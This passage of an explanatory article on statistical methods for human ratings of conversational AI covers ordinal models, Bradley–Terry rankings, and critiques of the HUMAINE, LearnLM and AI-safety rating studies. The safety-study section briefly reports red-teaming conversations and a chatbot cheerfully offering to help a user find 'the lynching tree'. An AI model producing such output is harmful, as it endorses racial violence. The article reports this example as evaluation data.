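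A better method starts with a decision about which differences are too small to matter. Many Bayesian analysts call this range a *region of practical equivalence*. For the invented study, the organisers might decide that a lead of less than 0.25 points in either direction is negligible. With a lead of 0.33 and a standard error of 0.206, and treating the posterior as a bell curve, the probabilities are:

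| Difference B − A | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| B ahead by more than 0.25 | 65% |
| Less than 0.25 either way | 35% |
| A ahead by more than 0.25 | 0.2% |

The probability that B is ahead is about 95%, even though the 95% interval includes zero. The interval includes zero because about 5.5% of the posterior lies below zero, and the interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end. So the study gives fairly good evidence that B is better, but little evidence about whether the lead is large enough to matter.

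The study is also too small to show equivalence. Even if the two systems had the same mean rating, the probability of a negligible difference would be only 78%. Reaching 95% would require a standard error of about 0.128, which would take about 2.6 times as many participants, raters and assessments.

The organisers should choose the region before they see the results. If they widened it to 0.5 points afterwards, the probability of a negligible difference would rise from 35% to 80% without any new data.

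### How often intervals contain the truth

The *coverage* of a method is the proportion of its intervals that contain the true value over many repeated studies. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured coverage for small AI evaluations in which each answer is right or wrong. For each experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies and generated 200 data sets per accuracy at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then compared Bayesian intervals with several conventional ones, including the usual estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. That interval relies on the *central limit theorem* (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve.

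With 100 independent questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior had close to the intended coverage at every sample size. The *Wilson interval*, a conventional formula for proportions, did too, so good coverage in this simple case doesn't require a Bayesian method.

Much of the CLT's failure comes from perfect and zero scores, for which the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. If true accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, these scores occur in half of all data sets with 3 questions, 18% of those with 10 and 2% of those with 100. Average ratings near the middle of a seven-point scale rarely have this problem, so the 92.5% doesn't apply to rated conversations.

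The experiment with clustered questions is closer to the problem of repeated raters, because each cluster's accuracy varied around the overall accuracy, much as raters' preferences vary around an average. Intervals based on clustered standard errors had too little coverage in small data sets. Only the Bayesian model with a term for clusters had the right coverage at all data set sizes.

The Bayesian intervals succeeded partly because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true values from the same distributions that the analysis used as priors. Under those conditions, 95% credible intervals contain the truth 95% of the time on average. When the researchers drew the true accuracy from other distributions, the intervals were too wide in small data sets with independent questions, while coverage stayed close to the target with clustered questions. But these checks kept the same distribution for how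 much clusters differ, so they didn't test a wrong prior for the group-level spread, which is the prior that matters most with few raters.

If the model or the prior is wrong, a 95% credible interval may not contain the true value 95% of the time. In *A Bayesian framework for multilevel data under model mis-specification*, Nobre, Stephens and colleagues (2026) simulated data with 30 to 70 clusters and 200 to 800 observations in each. A Bayesian regression that ignored the clusters had poor coverage despite the large samples. Their method, which reweights whole clusters as well as individual observations, kept coverage above 90%.

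Fitting the intercepts-only regression for the invented study as a Bayesian model with weak priors would barely change its standard error, so its intervals would still be much too narrow.

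## What if ratings are ordered categories or choices between two systems?

The regressions so far have treated a rating of 4 as the number four. But the rater chose the fourth of seven ordered categories, which may not be evenly spaced. In some studies, raters instead pick the better of two systems. Ordered categories and choices between two systems each have their own type of regression.

### What a linear model assumes about a rating scale

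A linear model of ratings on a seven-point scale assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. It usually also assumes that ratings are normally distributed around their predicted value, with the same spread everywhere on the scale. The second assumption can't hold exactly, because the ratings are whole numbers and can't exceed 7.

The upper limit matters most for lenient raters. Suppose two raters both prefer system B by one point. Their impressions vary with a standard deviation of 0.9, and they round each one to a whole number. One rater's impressions average 4 for A and 5 for B, and this rater's average ratings are also one point apart. The other rater is two points more lenient, with impressions averaging 6 and 7. Many of this rater's impressions of B are above 7 but are recorded as 7, so the ratings average 5.95 and 6.66, a difference of only 0.71. In a linear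 model, the two raters would appear to differ in how strongly they prefer B, when they differ only in leniency.

### The cumulative model

A *cumulative* or *ordered probit* model separates the impression from the box the rater ticks. It assumes that each rating starts as a *latent score*, a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes. The equation for this score is the one for single ratings:

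latent score = b₀ + P₀ + R₀ + (b₁ + P₁ + R₁)x + e

Six *thresholds*, c₁ to c₆, cut the latent scale into seven regions. The rating is 1 if the score is below c₁, 2 if it is between c₁ and c₂, and so on up to 7. If m is the predicted score and σ is the standard deviation of e, the probability of a rating of k is the area under the bell curve between two thresholds:

P(rating = k) = Φ((c_k − m)/σ) − Φ((c_{k−1} − m)/σ)

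Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below z. For the lowest and highest ratings, the missing thresholds are minus and plus infinity.

The linear equation predicted 3.57 for R03's rating of P01's conversation with B, and the actual rating was 4. With σ = 0.9 and thresholds at 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 6.5, the cumulative model gives a 35% chance of a 3, a 38% chance of a 4 and a 13% chance of a 5.

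The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, because the model estimates them from the data. *Ordinal Data Analysis* fits this kind of model to star ratings of 36 films and gets thresholds of 1.5, 2.25, 3.09 and 4.5. The four-star region is almost twice as wide as the two-star region, so a film has to improve more to get from three stars to five than from one star to three.

Ratings can't determine where the latent scale begins or how large its units are, so the software has to fix both. *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, a chapter of worked examples, describes two conventions. One fixes the outer thresholds, at 1.5 and 6.5 for a seven-point scale, which keeps the latent scores close to the original numbers. The brms package instead fixes the baseline at 0 and σ at 1, so its coefficients are in residual standard deviations. B's lead of 0.33 points would appear as about 0.37. The formula itself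 barely changes:

`rating ~ 1 + x + (1 + x | participant) + (1 + x | rater)`, with `family = cumulative("probit")`

Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain how to fit these models in brms. The slopes are still needed, because a cumulative model with only intercepts for people also overstates certainty about B's lead.

### False alarms, misses and reversals

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article that analysed ordered categories had treated them as numbers. They showed that this can produce false alarms, where equal groups appear to differ, and misses, where a real difference goes undetected. It can also reverse the apparent order of two groups. Averaging the answers to several rating questions doesn't solve the problem.

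These errors in comparing two groups arise when the groups' latent scores differ in spread. If the groups have the same thresholds and spread, the one with the higher latent mean always has the higher average rating. Suppose two chatbots both have a latent mean of 6 on the seven-point scale, but one is consistent (σ = 1) and the other erratic (σ = 2). The erratic chatbot's worst answers pull its average down, and its best answers can't make up for them because no rating can exceed 7. The average ratings are 5.93 for the consistent chatbot and 5.62 for the erratic one, so a linear model would report a difference although the latent means are equal.

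Two of the films in Liddell and Kruschke's ratings data change order depending on whether the model treats ratings as numbers or as ordered categories. *Bayesian data analysis 4*, a set of course notes for Psych 252, fits both kinds of model to six of the films. The table compares *Miss Sloane* with the sixth film in the set, whose percentages come from the fitted model. Zero on the latent scale is the first film's mean.

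| | *Miss Sloane* | Sixth film |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 15% | 2% |
| Two to four stars | 19% | 32% |
| Five stars | 66% | 66% |
| Average rating | 4.07 | 4.49 |
| Latent mean | 1.65 | 0.86 |
| Latent standard deviation | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The linear model puts *Miss Sloane* clearly below the sixth film, but the cumulative model puts it clearly above. This disagreement isn't explained by the choice between Bayesian and conventional methods. *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), a post on the blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, reports that a Bayesian linear model with the same hierarchical structure still led to different conclusions from the cumulative model.

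It is debatable which model is wrong here. The two films got about the same share of five-star ratings, and *Miss Sloane* got far more one-star ratings, so most people would say that audiences liked the sixth film better. The cumulative model gives *Miss Sloane* the higher latent mean because only a very wide bell curve can fit 15% one-star and 66% five-star ratings. For such a wide curve to have 66% of its area above the highest threshold, its centre must lie far above that threshold. The high mean therefore depends on the curve's shape above the threshold, where all scores become five stars, and the ratings contain no information about that shape. Kruschke argues for trusting the model that describes the data better, and the cumulative model does reproduce the observed percentages much more closely, but that close fit doesn't confirm the shape of the curve above the highest threshold.

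Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, suggest checking for *stochastic dominance* before choosing a model. One group dominates another if, at every point on the scale, it has at least as large a share of ratings at or above that point. It then makes sense to call that group higher. If neither group dominates, comparing their averages can mislead under either model. The sixth film passes this test against *Miss Sloane*, apart from a negligible difference in the share of five-star ratings. *The Infiltrator*, another of the six, does not. It had a smaller share of five-star ratings than *Miss Sloane*, at 48%, but a larger share of ratings of four or five stars, at 79% against 76%. Which film did better depends on whether great enthusiasm counts for more than broad approval. An organiser comparing a brilliant but erratic chatbot with a dependable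 one has to make the same decision.

### Does the ordinal model detect more?

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested the two models on simulated evaluations of generated text. They fitted cumulative models to human ratings from six data sets, then used the estimated variances and thresholds to simulate experiments with two systems. Each simulated participant rated 25 texts. The cumulative model with participant and item terms detected real differences more often than its linear counterpart in every setting, especially when the difference was small and the ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts per system, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100.

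That is a large gain, but the researchers generated the data from the cumulative model, which favoured it. They also corrected the linear model's p-values for small samples, but not the cumulative model's. Every simulation included a real difference, so the results can't show whether the cumulative model would also have produced more false positives. The researchers ran 100 experiments per setting, so each estimate of power could easily be off by several percentage points. The text came from generators from 2020 and earlier. Current chatbots may get many more top scores, which would make the choice of model matter more, or they may differ so clearly that either model would detect the difference.

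### Raters who avoid the ends of the scale

A rater's intercept moves all of that rater's scores up or down, so it can't describe someone who rarely gives a 1 or a 7. Such a rater has outer thresholds further out than other people's, so their impression must be more extreme before they choose either score.

Suppose a cautious rater's thresholds are one and a half times as far from the middle of the scale as usual, so the highest is 7.75 instead of 6.5. If a conversation makes an average impression of 7, with σ = 0.9, an ordinary rater gives it a 7 about 71% of the time and the cautious rater only 20% of the time. A preference of 1.5 points between systems on the latent scale also shrinks to roughly one point in the cautious rater's ratings, so a linear model would estimate a weaker preference.

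Estimating six thresholds for each rater takes a lot of data. In the invented study, each rater gives only ten ratings and leaves many of the categories unused. Partial pooling helps by pulling each rater's thresholds towards the average. A simpler model gives each rater just an intercept and one factor that stretches or compresses all the thresholds together.

Educational testing has used related models for decades, because a student's essay mark depends partly on who marks it. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, trace one widely used version, the *many-facet Rasch model*, to work by Linacre in 1989. In the terms of a chatbot evaluation, it can be written as

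log(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − s_k

The left side compares the probabilities of two neighbouring ratings. Quality belongs to the conversation, difficulty to the criterion (for example, accuracy or clarity), and severity to the rater. The last term, s_k, is the extra difficulty of moving from rating k − 1 to k. The cumulative model divides the scale differently, but both models add the effects of people and conversations on a latent scale.

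In the standard many-facet model, all raters have the same steps and are equally consistent. Mignemi and colleagues let each rater have their own steps s_k and consistency. Their model also includes a rater's bias towards a particular subject, the influence of whatever the rater judged just before, and gradual changes such as fatigue. The bias terms are the most important addition for comparing chatbots, because a model in which raters differ only in severity is another intercepts-only model.

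Mignemi and colleagues recommend separate priors for each rater when there are only about five, because such a small sample gives little information about raters in general. This suits an exam board with a fixed panel, but not an evaluation meant to generalise to new raters.

### The case for the linear model

The main advantage of the linear model is that its results are on the scale the raters used. "System B scores 0.33 points higher" is easier to understand than "0.37 residual standard deviations on a latent scale", which needs explaining. An analyst can convert a cumulative model's results to the rating scale by calculating each system's expected rating in every posterior draw and taking the difference. This calculation must also average over raters and participants, and it treats the categories as numbers, as the linear model does, but only for the summary. Alternatively, the analyst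 can report the probability that each system gets a 6 or 7.

The two models also often agree. In the Psych 252 refit, four of the six films have latent standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.3, and both models rank those four in the same order. The ranking changes only for *Miss Sloane* and one other film, both of which have latent standard deviations of about 3.

Linear and ordered-category models would probably agree in the invented study, because its average rating is 4.6 and, with evenly spaced thresholds, only about 9% of ratings would be 7s and 1% would be 1s. Choosing a linear model would therefore matter much less than leaving out the slopes. *LearnLM* also used a linear model for seven-point ratings, and some specialists in rating data start from one too. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (Mignemi and Manolopoulou, 2024) first models a rating as the sum of the subject's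 true score, the rater's bias and a residual, and treats coarse rating scales as an extension.

The linear model is risky when many ratings pile up at one end of the scale, when one system's ratings vary much more than the other's, or when the question is whether a preference differs between strict and lenient raters. A histogram of each system's ratings shows the first two problems. If the linear and cumulative models give different results, the histogram usually shows why.

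### Choices between two systems

When raters only say which system is better, the usual starting point is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each system i a skill θᵢ and sets the probability that raters prefer i to j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

If B wins 60% of its comparisons with A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference in skill is log 1.5, or 0.41. If a third system C also wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the model predicts that C beats A with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. This lets an analyst rank systems that were never compared directly, but it also means that a single set of skills can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Only differences in skill affect the probabilities, so the analyst fixes the zero point, for instance by making the skills sum to zero.

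Raters sometimes see no difference. Davidson's extension adds a parameter ν for the tendency to declare a tie. With δ = θᵢ − θⱼ, the three outcomes have these relative weights:

i wins : tie : j wins = e^(δ/2) : ν : e^(−δ/2)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probabilities. Ties are most common between equally good systems, which tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), or 10% of the time when ν = 0.22. At this ν, if B's skill is 0.41 higher than A's, B wins 54% of comparisons, A wins 36%, and 10% are ties. B's odds of winning rather than losing are still 1.5 to 1.

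The hierarchical version adds a deviation for each rater r and system:

δ = (θᵢ + R_ri) − (θⱼ + R_rj)

The rater deviations play the same role as the slopes in a regression for ratings. Participants can have deviations too when other people judge their conversations. There is no leniency term because raters don't give scores. The difference in skill between two systems now determines the chance of winning for a typical rater, and the win rate among all raters is closer to 50%. If raters' preferences between A and B had a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, a system with a 60% chance of winning for a typical rater would win only about 56% of the time among all raters.

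### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study that ranked 28 AI models using a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. The study recruited 23,404 participants in the US and UK through Prolific, a research recruitment company. Each participant chose a topic and talked with two anonymous AI models side by side for at least three turns, sending both the same messages. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions, including which model was better overall. This produced 119,890 judgements, five for each of 23,978 comparisons. The regression estimates separate skills for each question, so the overall ranking depends only on the 23,978 judgements of which model was better overall.

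Recruitment covered 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. The regression gives each AI model a general skill plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnic and political groups. It partially pools these adjustments, with a separate spread for each of the three characteristics. The prior for each spread is exponential with a mean of 1/12, which favours small differences between groups. An adjustment of that size would shift an even comparison between two models to roughly 52 to 48.

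Still, an AI model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

The study recruited similar numbers from groups that make up very different shares of the population, so its sample does not represent the population. *Post-stratification* corrects for this. In each posterior draw, the researchers multiplied every group's adjustment by that group's share in the census and added the results to the AI model's general skill. The correction covers only the characteristics in the regression. People who sign up for paid research may differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics, and the study did not adjust for education or gender. The regression also assumes that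 the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. The researchers checked this assumption for tie rates and found that combinations of two characteristics accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% posterior probability of being the best of the 28 AI models. That probability depends on the regression, its priors and the models included. An earlier release, Prolific's *HUMAINE*, reported about 97% with 27 models. Prolific's *Product Updates* later reported that the leaderboard had nearly 27,000 evaluators and 29 models, including the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

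The regression has no term for the individual participant, even though people could complete the task once for each demographic group they belonged to and return for later batches. Petrova and colleagues write that the hierarchical model handles the statistical implications of this design, but its demographic terms capture only preferences that a whole group shares. Someone who likes short answers more than other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics will bring that preference to every comparison.

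The effect of leaving out a participant term depends on how many people made more than one comparison. There were only 574 more comparisons than participants. If the 23,404 participants are all different people, at most 2.4% of the comparisons are repeats, and a participant term would change almost nothing. If that figure counts some people more than once, repeats could be common. For example, if everyone made three comparisons with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect would be 1.2. A 95.6% probability corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 standard errors over a single rival, and allowing for this design effect would reduce the probability to about 94%. The missing term is therefore unlikely to change which AI model ranks first, though it could matter more among the lower-ranked models, whose scores were already too close to separate.

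## How has the method been used in evaluations of conversational AI?

HUMAINE collected short comparisons from thousands of people. Evaluations that need experts usually involve far fewer people and require more work from each, so their results depend more on how the analyst handles repeated ratings. Google's evaluation of its AI tutor LearnLM is a useful example because *LearnLM* describes the study, the regression and the reason for choosing it.

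### The LearnLM evaluation

LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro further trained to follow teachers' instructions on how to tutor. The LearnLM team compared it with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the original Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the versions available in October 2024.

The team first wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a learning goal, an opening message and a character for the learner. In one, a bored high school student wants a quick explanation of Yorick's skull in *Hamlet* and keeps steering the conversation off topic. Educators with tutoring experience played the learners. Each participant acted out a scenario with LearnLM and with one rival system, in random order and without knowing which was which, and could then stop or pick another scenario. This produced 2,360 conversations, or 1,180 pairs.

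A separate group of educators rated the transcripts. For each conversation, a rater scored the tutor on 29 statements, such as "does not give away answers too quickly". The rater then compared the two tutors by answering five questions, each on a seven-point scale.

The paper's overview reports 186 participants and 248 raters, but its detailed sections report 168 and 228. The discrepancy hardly affects precision, since the smaller numbers would raise the standard error by about 5% at most.

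The paper reports 10,192 expert assessments of 1,180 pairs, or 8.6 per pair, but also says that an average of three experts assessed each pair. The larger figure may count questionnaires, since each rater filled in three per pair, one for each conversation and one for the comparison. That would make about 3,400 reviews, or 2.9 per pair.

### The regression and its results

The team used hierarchical regressions to "avoid artificially inflating our certainty", because participants talked with each system several times and raters assessed each system several times. They chose a Bayesian analysis because it gives the probability of a hypothesis directly.

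The team fitted a separate linear regression for each question, with random effects for the person answering and the scenario. The average scores had normal priors centred on the middle of the rating scale, and the group-level standard deviations had half-Cauchy priors. The team ran four chains, each with 1,000 warmup draws and 2,000 kept draws, and reported the posterior mean and the 95% highest posterior density interval. The paper doesn't give the scale of the half-Cauchy priors, but it would make little difference with more than 200 raters.

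If the team fitted the comparisons with each rival separately, the regression would be

`preference ~ 1 + (1 | rater) + (1 | scenario)`

On average, raters preferred LearnLM by 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These percentages measure how strongly raters preferred LearnLM, not its win rate. If 100% means that every rater called LearnLM "much better", the 11% lead is a third of a point on a scale from −3 to +3, about the same as system B's lead in the invented study.

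The participants were less impressed with LearnLM. They preferred it to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and the other two systems. This doesn't show that they found the three equally good, because showing that would require a region of practical equivalence. The paper also never reports the probability that LearnLM is better, although it cites such probabilities as one reason for using Bayesian methods.

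The team used the same kind of regression to study first impressions. Participants who found a tutor warm and competent were more willing to use it again. The regression had intercepts for participant, scenario and tutor, so the pattern could not be explained solely by some participants giving high ratings in general. A conversation that went well could still have raised all three ratings.

### What the missing terms could do

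As described, the regression for the raters' answers has no term for the conversation pair or for the participant who played the learner. The model would therefore have treated agreement among the raters of a pair as partly independent evidence.

The invented study's variances give a rough idea of the effect if we assume that the 1,180 pairs and 3,400 reviews were split evenly among the three rivals, and that everyone within each group did the same amount of work. Raters of the same pair share a variance of 0.5, which could come from chance in those two conversations or from the participant's lasting influence.

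| How the shared variance of 0.5 arises | Standard error of LearnLM's lead over one rival |
|---|---|
| Treated as independent noise | 0.060 |
| Luck in a single pair of conversations | 0.067 |
| Lasting influence of the participant | 0.078 |

The scenario term accounts for some or most of the luck in individual pairs. Every pair belongs to one scenario, so lucky pairs make the scenario averages vary more than independent noise would, and the model attributes this extra variation to scenarios. The term can't fully account for a participant's lasting influence, because the same participant may appear in several scenarios. The regression would probably give a standard error between 0.060 and 0.067 when the correct value could be as high as 0.078, so the intervals might need to be up to about 30% wider.

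Even then, the lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be more than four standard errors from zero. The standard error would be larger still if a few participants acted out many of the scenarios, but the main results seem likely to hold. The paper doesn't report its estimated variances or refit the model with the missing terms, so how much its intervals would change is unknown.

The model for individual tutors' scores has the more serious problem, because it includes varying intercepts but no varying slopes. Small differences between tutors on the 29 statements therefore deserve more caution than the direct comparisons do.

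### The medical study

The same paper includes a smaller study that used 50 medical scenarios to compare LearnLM only with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Eighteen medical students held 290 conversations, and nine physicians who teach medicine rated them, with a median of three reviews per conversation. That makes about eight pairs of conversations per student and 48 reviews per physician.

The physicians favoured LearnLM on all five comparative questions, including by 6.1% on better tutoring and by 6.8% on being more like a very good human tutor. The students favoured it by 9.9% on enjoyment, but the paper doesn't consider their preferences decisive.

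The physicians' preference counted as the clearer result although it was smaller than the students'. There were half as many physicians as students, but they supplied about three times as many judgements. On the same reading of the percentages, their 6.1% preference is about 0.18 points. If the physicians differed as much in their preferences as the invented study's raters, the variation between nine people would alone contribute √(0.4/9) = 0.21 points to the standard error, and the lead could easily be due to which nine physicians took part. The result is convincing only if they largely agreed with each other, and the paper doesn't report how much they differed.

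LearnLM led on all five questions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same nine physicians answered all five about the same conversations. The paper also reports that a clear majority of the physicians' assessments favoured LearnLM when ties are excluded. Each physician completed 48 reviews, so a few enthusiastic physicians could have produced much of that majority. The paper presents the work as a feasibility study, which is fair, because it showed that the evaluation procedure works in medicine but nine raters provide little evidence about physicians in general.

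### The arena for learning

Five months after *LearnLM*, the same team published *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). In this study, 189 educators played learners in 1,333 pairs of conversations, and 206 experts made 4,306 assessments, an average of 3.2 per pair. The systems tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and two versions of GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all five.

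Excluding ties, the raters judged Gemini 2.5 Pro the better tutor in 61% to 82% of assessments, depending on the rival. The participants who had played the learners ranked it equal to ChatGPT-4o, the version then used in the ChatGPT app, for helping them reach their learning goals. One participant said a lazy student would have loved ChatGPT-4o but considered it a poor tutor.

The paper gives credible intervals for the scores on its 25 teaching criteria and *bootstrapped* confidence intervals for the rankings. A bootstrap draws a new data set at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranking. The spread of the rankings over many draws gives the interval, which depends on the unit drawn. Drawing single assessments treats all 4,306 as independent. Drawing whole pairs keeps the three assessments of each pair together but doesn't account for a rater having judged many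 pairs. Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap draws both the rows and the columns of a data table, which here could be participants and raters.

The paper doesn't say what the team resampled, and it doesn't describe the regression behind the credible intervals. The rankings use Bradley–Terry scores, following the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

The choice would probably not change which model came out ahead, even in the closest contest, where Gemini beat ChatGPT-4o 61% of the time. With about 1,080 assessments per rival, drawing single assessments would give an interval of roughly 58% to 64%. With the invented study's intraclass correlations, the interval should be about 56% to 66%.

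The figure of 1,080 assumes that every pair of conversations included Gemini. The paper doesn't state this, but its numbers suggest it. Each scenario had about 27 pairs, with 6.8 for each match-up of two systems, which implies four match-ups rather than the ten that five systems could form. The comments the paper quotes also all seem to come from comparisons with Gemini. If every pair did include Gemini, the order of the other four systems is based entirely on how each did against it. That order depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that results against a common opponent predict how two systems would compare directly, which a bootstrap can't test.

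### Raters who see different dangers

In *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) focused more on the raters than on comparing systems. They analysed 101,286 safety ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke one chatbot into giving unsafe answers. In one conversation, the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait while the user looked for "the lynching tree". Among American raters, 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters called the conversation unsafe.

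In total, 252 people in the United States and India rated the conversations, giving about 400 ratings each. They answered detailed questions about each conversation, and the researchers combined each person's answers into a single rating of safe, unsure or unsafe. A rating was unsafe if any of the answers was unsafe.

The researchers fitted cumulative probit models with an intercept for each rater and each conversation, then added different predictors. An earlier version of the paper, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* by Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), mentions seven models, but both versions list eight. Three used all the conversations, and five used only those that an expert had labelled for degree of harm.

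The researchers compared the models by estimating how well each would predict unseen ratings. They used the *expected log predictive density* (ELPD), which sums the log probabilities a model assigns to such ratings, so higher is better.

| Added to the rater and conversation intercepts | ELPD, all conversations | ELPD, conversations with a harm label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −56,412 | −35,303 |
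| Demographics | −47,374 | −26,554 |
| Demographics, with rater slopes for harm | Not fitted | −26,514 |
| Interactions between race and other characteristics | −47,349 | −26,548 |
| The same interactions, with rater slopes for harm | Not fitted | −26,510 |

The models below the first row also include either the phase of data collection or the degree of harm. Values can't be compared across columns because they come from different sets of ratings.

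Much of the large improvement in ELPD from the first row to the second is probably an artefact. ELPD is a sum over ratings, so it becomes less negative when there are fewer ratings. Forty-four of the 252 raters had not reported their race, and regression software normally drops rows with missing predictors. That would remove about 17% of the raters, which is close to the 16% by which ELPD for all conversations moved towards zero. The change was 25% in the other column, so missing race data may not explain all of it. The share of variance explained by the whole model barely changed, from 59% to 60% for all conversations, which makes sense because a rater's intercept already captures how strict that person is, whatever the reason.

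In the lower rows, letting raters differ in how strongly they responded to the degree of harm improved ELPD by 38 or 39. Adding the demographic interactions, the paper's main subject, to the models with harm labels improved it by only 4 to 6. Homan and colleagues report no standard errors for these differences, so it is unclear whether an improvement of 4 to 6 is more than chance. They acknowledge that the models with and without interactions predicted about equally well.

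This comparison somewhat understates the value of demographics, though, because the method estimates how well a model predicts one more rating from a rater whose other ratings were used to fit it. Age or ethnicity would help more in predicting the ratings of a new rater, and testing that would require leaving out all of a rater's ratings at once.

The rater intercepts also keep the demographic results appropriately uncertain. Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content. The paper calls this result striking, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes a ratio of 1, or no difference. Only ten raters were Indigenous, counting all education levels. At 400 ratings each, they would have supplied about 4,000 ratings, and a model without rater terms could have made the estimate look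 precise.

There was stronger evidence that East Asian women were less likely to report unsafe content than expected from the separate effects of ethnicity and gender (coefficient −0.78, interval −1.46 to −0.13). Older raters also reported less unsafe content than younger ones, although one passage in the paper states the opposite.

A few rows in the table of results reflect only the prior. Only one rater identified as nonbinary, so most combinations of that category with an ethnic group had no members. The table still gives these combinations intervals of about −3.2 to 3.2, which match a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1. The paper reports a scale of 2.5, which would give about −8 to 8. Such a difference in scale could noticeably change the results for groups with very few raters.

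### Human and automated graders in one model

Language models now do much of the grading that people once did. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes analysing human and automated graders together. Each grader, human or machine, is a level of one factor, so a single regression can both compare the systems and check the graders.

The paper follows an imaginary researcher called Florence, who scores answers from two language models on a ten-point scale. Florence then brings in colleagues and several automated graders. In the hierarchical version of the model, each grader has an intercept, and the intercepts come from one distribution for people and another for machines:

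grader's intercept ~ Normal(average for that type, spread for that type)

The difference between the two averages shows whether machines are generally stricter than people. As with the teachers and novices, partial pooling pulls each grader towards the average for their type. An individual grader can still differ from that average, so Florence could look for the automated grader whose scores are closest to the human ones.

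Other versions of the model are designed to measure specific biases. One gives every combination of grader and language model its own coefficient, which can reveal a grader that favours answers from its own model family. Another is for choices between two answers, and gives each grader a slope for the difference in length to detect a preference for longer answers. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short introduction to the method, adds that the same approach works for pass-or-fail results and counts of mistakes.

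The model can also explain low agreement between graders. Florence calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of this agreement, and gets a value below zero. Agreement rises substantially when the model removes each grader's overall strictness from the predicted scores, because the graders mostly agreed about which answers were better but used different parts of the scale.

All of these results come from simulated data, so they show what the method can detect when a bias exists, but not how biased real automated graders are. The hierarchical model fitted no better than one without the hierarchy, which Dubois and colleagues expected because they had simulated the data without a hierarchy. They advise choosing the simpler model in such cases unless there are other reasons for the hierarchy. The study design can be such a reason, because three people and three automated graders, as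 in their example, are too few for a comparison of fit to show whether the hierarchy is needed.

The hierarchical version has only intercepts for graders, so it assumes that they all have the same preference between the two language models. This is the assumption that the version for detecting favouritism is meant to test. A real evaluation could combine the two versions:

`score ~ system * type + (1 + system | grader)`

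Here `type` is whether the rater is human or automated. The regression should also include a term for each answer, like the conversation term for rated conversations. Without it, the estimated differences between language models would appear too precise. The estimated differences between human and automated raters would appear less precise than they should, because an answer's quality cancels when both score it.

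### The right terms without Bayes, and Bayes without the right terms

Using Bayesian software and including the right terms are separate decisions, and several recent studies made only one of them.

Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, used Bayesian regressions on 7,960 conversations between 1,394 people and 21 language models to find out which qualities people reward in AI answers. The regressions included terms for conversations nested within people and for the language models. Adding the language-model terms improved ELPD by 504.9, with a standard error of 30.5. The safety study's model comparisons have no such measure of uncertainty.

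Well-reasoned, nuanced answers got higher scores (coefficient 1.22, credible interval 1.15 to 1.29). The regression had no person-specific slopes for reasoning, though people probably differed in how much they valued it, because those who wanted AI to reflect their own values gave it less weight. With so many people, the omission matters little for the average coefficient. Even if the coefficient varied between people with a standard deviation of 1, the interval would be only about a quarter wider.

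*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of a similar question, did include those slopes, letting the effect of a feature of the answers vary between participants and between conversations. It used a form of maximum likelihood instead of a Bayesian fit. As another check on the variation between people, the researchers randomly split each participant's conversations into halves and estimated that person's slope in each half. Chance errors in the two halves are unrelated, so the covariance between the two sets of slopes estimates how much people's lasting preferences vary. The researchers averaged this estimate over 50 random splits. An analyst with enough conversations per person could use the same method to check a Bayesian model's group-level standard deviation.

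The speech study by Girard and colleagues, published in November 2026, also included the right listener terms in a model fitted without Bayesian methods. In *Tailored to you*, the choice of terms depended partly on whether the software could fit them.

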